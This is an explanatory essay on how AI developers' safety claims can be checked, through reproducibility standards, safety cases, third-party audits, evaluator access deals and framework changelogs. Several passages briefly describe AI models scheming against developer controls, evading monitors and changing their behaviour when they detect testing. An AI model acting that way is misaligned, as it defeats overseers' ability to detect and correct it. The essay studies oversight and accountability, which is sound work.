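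Suppose the old safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and the new ones stop 95%. The claim that the new safeguards are the "strongest yet" is then true, but someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, down from 88%. And if a successful attack on the new model does three times as much damage, the expected damage per attempt is 50% higher than before.

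The phrase contains no figures, so a reader would have to look for them elsewhere in the system card or in tests by outsiders. Gray Swan's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats on tests doesn't help, because it concerns the model's behaviour, not the barriers against misuse.

On its own, then, the phrase makes a comparison without supporting it, and even a perfect comparison wouldn't show that the safeguards are good enough. Anyone who quotes the phrase alone as reassurance is likely to mislead people. Both points would hold even if the person who wrote it was scrupulously honest.

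### What evidence does each kind of claim need?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) answer the question about evidence for five types of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and the exact model version |
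| Improvement from safety training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The model before this training, the training set-up and the tests |
| Summary of attacks by outside testers | The testers found no dangerous help with weapons | What the testers tried, what counted as dangerous and why |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The jailbreaks, the written principles behind the training, the scoring rules and the model version |
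| Overall risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications and the scoring rules |

One argument is that the claims with the largest consequences tend to come with the least evidence. Researchers who report a result in image recognition usually publish their code and test data, while a developer that concludes its model poses little risk to society often publishes almost nothing that would let someone retrace its reasoning.

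Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, to require researchers to list every safety claim in a paper, say which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and report the uncertainty in their figures. They would also have to publish the evidence unless it was dangerous, in which case a confidential panel would examine it. If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, the claim could appear only as background. In the proposal's invented example, a developer that has monitored its model for 90 days without a serious incident can mention this but can't use it to justify a release.

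Rechecking the result would probably catch the copying error behind "our tests found no dangerous capability", because a checker with the logs could recount the break-ins. It wouldn't catch a badly designed test, such as a safety benchmark that mostly measures ability, because repeating the test gives the same bad answer. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Stating the test conditions warns readers about this problem but doesn't solve it.

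The proposal covers only conference papers, whereas parents and legislators mostly see advertisements and system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of peer review and that regulators give reviewed findings more weight. These incentives may improve the research behind a system card, but they won't improve the card itself much unless developers apply the same rules to it.

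### Safety cases

Even with a complete set of test results, readers must still work out why the results mean that the model is safe. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

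OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models scheme against their developers, shows how such an argument might work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess. They concern "subversion", which means a model working against its developer's controls:

- Training didn't encourage subversion.
- Strong tests don't provoke it.
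- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

How much a clean record shows depends on what share of attempts OpenAI's monitors catch. If they catch half, the chance of missing all of ten attempts is only about 0.1%, so a clean record is good evidence. If they catch 5%, that chance is 60%, and a clean record shows very little.

A safety case would therefore help with reports like those Stein-Perlman criticised, in which companies published results and declared a model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. It wouldn't necessarily catch the copying error, because a logical argument could still cite the faulty summary table. A safety case can also leave out a danger nobody thought of. Lee and colleagues point out that this is more likely with AI than with aircraft, because developers discover many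 of a model's abilities only after training it. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model has changed.

They add that AI developers often argue that a system is no worse than what people used before. The older system may never have been certified as safe, so this argument has the same weakness as the claim "strongest safeguards yet".

### Third-party audits

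Checking a safety claim still requires someone to read the developer's logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They could interview the two researchers who recorded the break-in and find out why the press office never heard about it.

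Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to Level 2, where auditors would see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at Level 4, and neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. For now, auditors can check whether a claim matches the evidence they see, but they can't be sure the company has shown them everything.

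Confidential access already helps evaluators check safety claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators tried to mark every conclusion that relied on material the public couldn't see.

An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state when its conclusions stop applying. The available tests also limit auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, says it is very hard to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model.

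### Which developers have let evaluators in?

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic and OpenAI have also named their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware and office space, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises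 their tasks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to limited redactions that it can publicly dispute |
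| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
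| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than some researchers had expected. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally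 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

### Listing every change to a commitment

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current safety framework won't notice if the company has quietly dropped a promise. Zhu points out that each unannounced change becomes the auditor's new baseline.

California requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. The EU's code of practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company could arguably satisfy both by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", without saying which requirements had changed.

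Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose in 2025 that it had weakened its commitment to give outside researchers access. Zhu thinks a redline, which marks every edit, would also comply. But readers would still have to work out which edits mattered, and a company could bury one important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

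The rule wouldn't reveal that a company had broken a promise it left unchanged, and it wouldn't make wording such as "may consider" any more binding. But following it would take little work, since the company already has both versions. The EU's AI Office receives every update from companies that have signed the code, so it could check their lists without new powers.

### Will the forms become box-ticking?

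The commenter on Scholl's post who compared Dan Hendrycks's X-Risk Sheets to psychology students' safety forms was referring to the sheet for a paper on using AI to forecast events. In it, the researchers argued that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. The commenter thought researchers could write something equally abstract about most AI papers, whether or not the work made anyone safer.

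The employee of Hendrycks who defended the sheets added that a standard form stops researchers from choosing which questions to answer or changing their claims to suit each listener.

Both have a point, and much depends on what the form asks. A developer can answer "How might this work reduce risk?" with a story more easily than "Which prompts did you use, and how many times did the model fail?" The developer could still avoid the second question by saying that the prompts were too dangerous to share, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers reject that excuse. Someone competent still has to read the answers. Brundage and colleagues also worry about audits becoming a checkbox exercise, and suggest a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

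### Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

An auditor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to please it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed, says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Some signatories work for evaluators such as Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in good terms, but these conditions also restrict the evaluators.

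Accenture appears to fail the first condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Readers should know about these ties when they weigh a favourable report, though the ties don't show that Accenture's findings will be wrong.

METR's ties to AI companies are not only financial. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

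Developers can get lenient audits even from honest auditors. If a developer chooses the least strict of five auditors, the report will probably be too favourable even though the auditor believes what it wrote. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent developers from shopping around, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits.

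An auditor also needs employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk. The open letter asks for protection from retaliation for evaluators, but not for the employees who speak to them.

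These problems are reasons to want better audits, but a compromised auditor can still publish useful evidence. If the auditor describes its methods and what it couldn't see, readers can ask the same five questions about the audit.

### Will developers say less to avoid accusations?

One possible reason for greenhushing, or playing down how green a company is, is that the company thinks silence is safer than a claim critics can attack. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts some silence of this kind, and the comparison between BP and Exxon fits it, but a model and one pair of oil companies are weak evidence for how often it happens.

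Some AI developers have said little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a safety report and published no account of its framework revisions. But a company that wanted to save time or protect its secrets would have done the same, so xAI's silence isn't good evidence that it feared accusations.

OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against this. Several states had sued it over its safety claims, yet it announced its outside assessments the day California filed its complaint. It had already negotiated terms with the evaluators, and the White House accord gave it a reason to go ahead, so its example may be weak evidence of how companies under less pressure would behave.

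If critics treat every bad result in a system card as an admission of wrongdoing, other developers have a reason to leave bad results out. To reduce this risk, they should criticise a developer for claiming more than its results support, and give it credit for publishing results that reveal the overclaim.

### What about unfounded accusations?

False accusations can lose an honest company customers and force it to pay legal fees. They may also be common even if critics are fairly careful. Suppose 10 of 100 safety claims are misleading. A critic correctly identifies nine of them, but also wrongly calls nine of the other 90 misleading. Half of her 18 accusations are then false.

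The best protection is to publish the answers to all five questions, so that the company can point out any that are wrong. Critics should also send the company their findings before publishing them. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. Zhu released the data behind the study of silent revisions and promised to correct any classification that a developer showed to be wrong.

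### What may a critic fairly say?

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Most people would take this to mean that evaluators could talk to OpenAI staff and read internal messages. Under the terms announced in November, they mostly can't. A critic can therefore fairly say that the programme is narrower than Altman led people to expect, and that describing it with his phrase would be misleading. The critic should also include OpenAI's reply, reported by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

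Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, went further and wrote that the company wants to "quietly walk back" an "awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, so he may know things that outsiders don't, though he also has a dispute with the company. An outside critic can quote him but shouldn't present his view of OpenAI's motives as her own finding.

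Gyges similarly cites METR's weaknesses to suggest that Anthropic's plan looks like "an attempt to evade oversight". The weaknesses are real, but a company that sincerely overestimated METR could have made the same plan, a possibility Gyges also allows.

A critic can say more about what a company knew as she gathers evidence. If she tells the company about a misleading claim and it leaves the claim up, she can say that it has known about the objection since then. If she finds an email showing that the claim's author had seen contrary test results, she can report that too. Before she writes that someone lied, she needs evidence that the person thought the claim was false.
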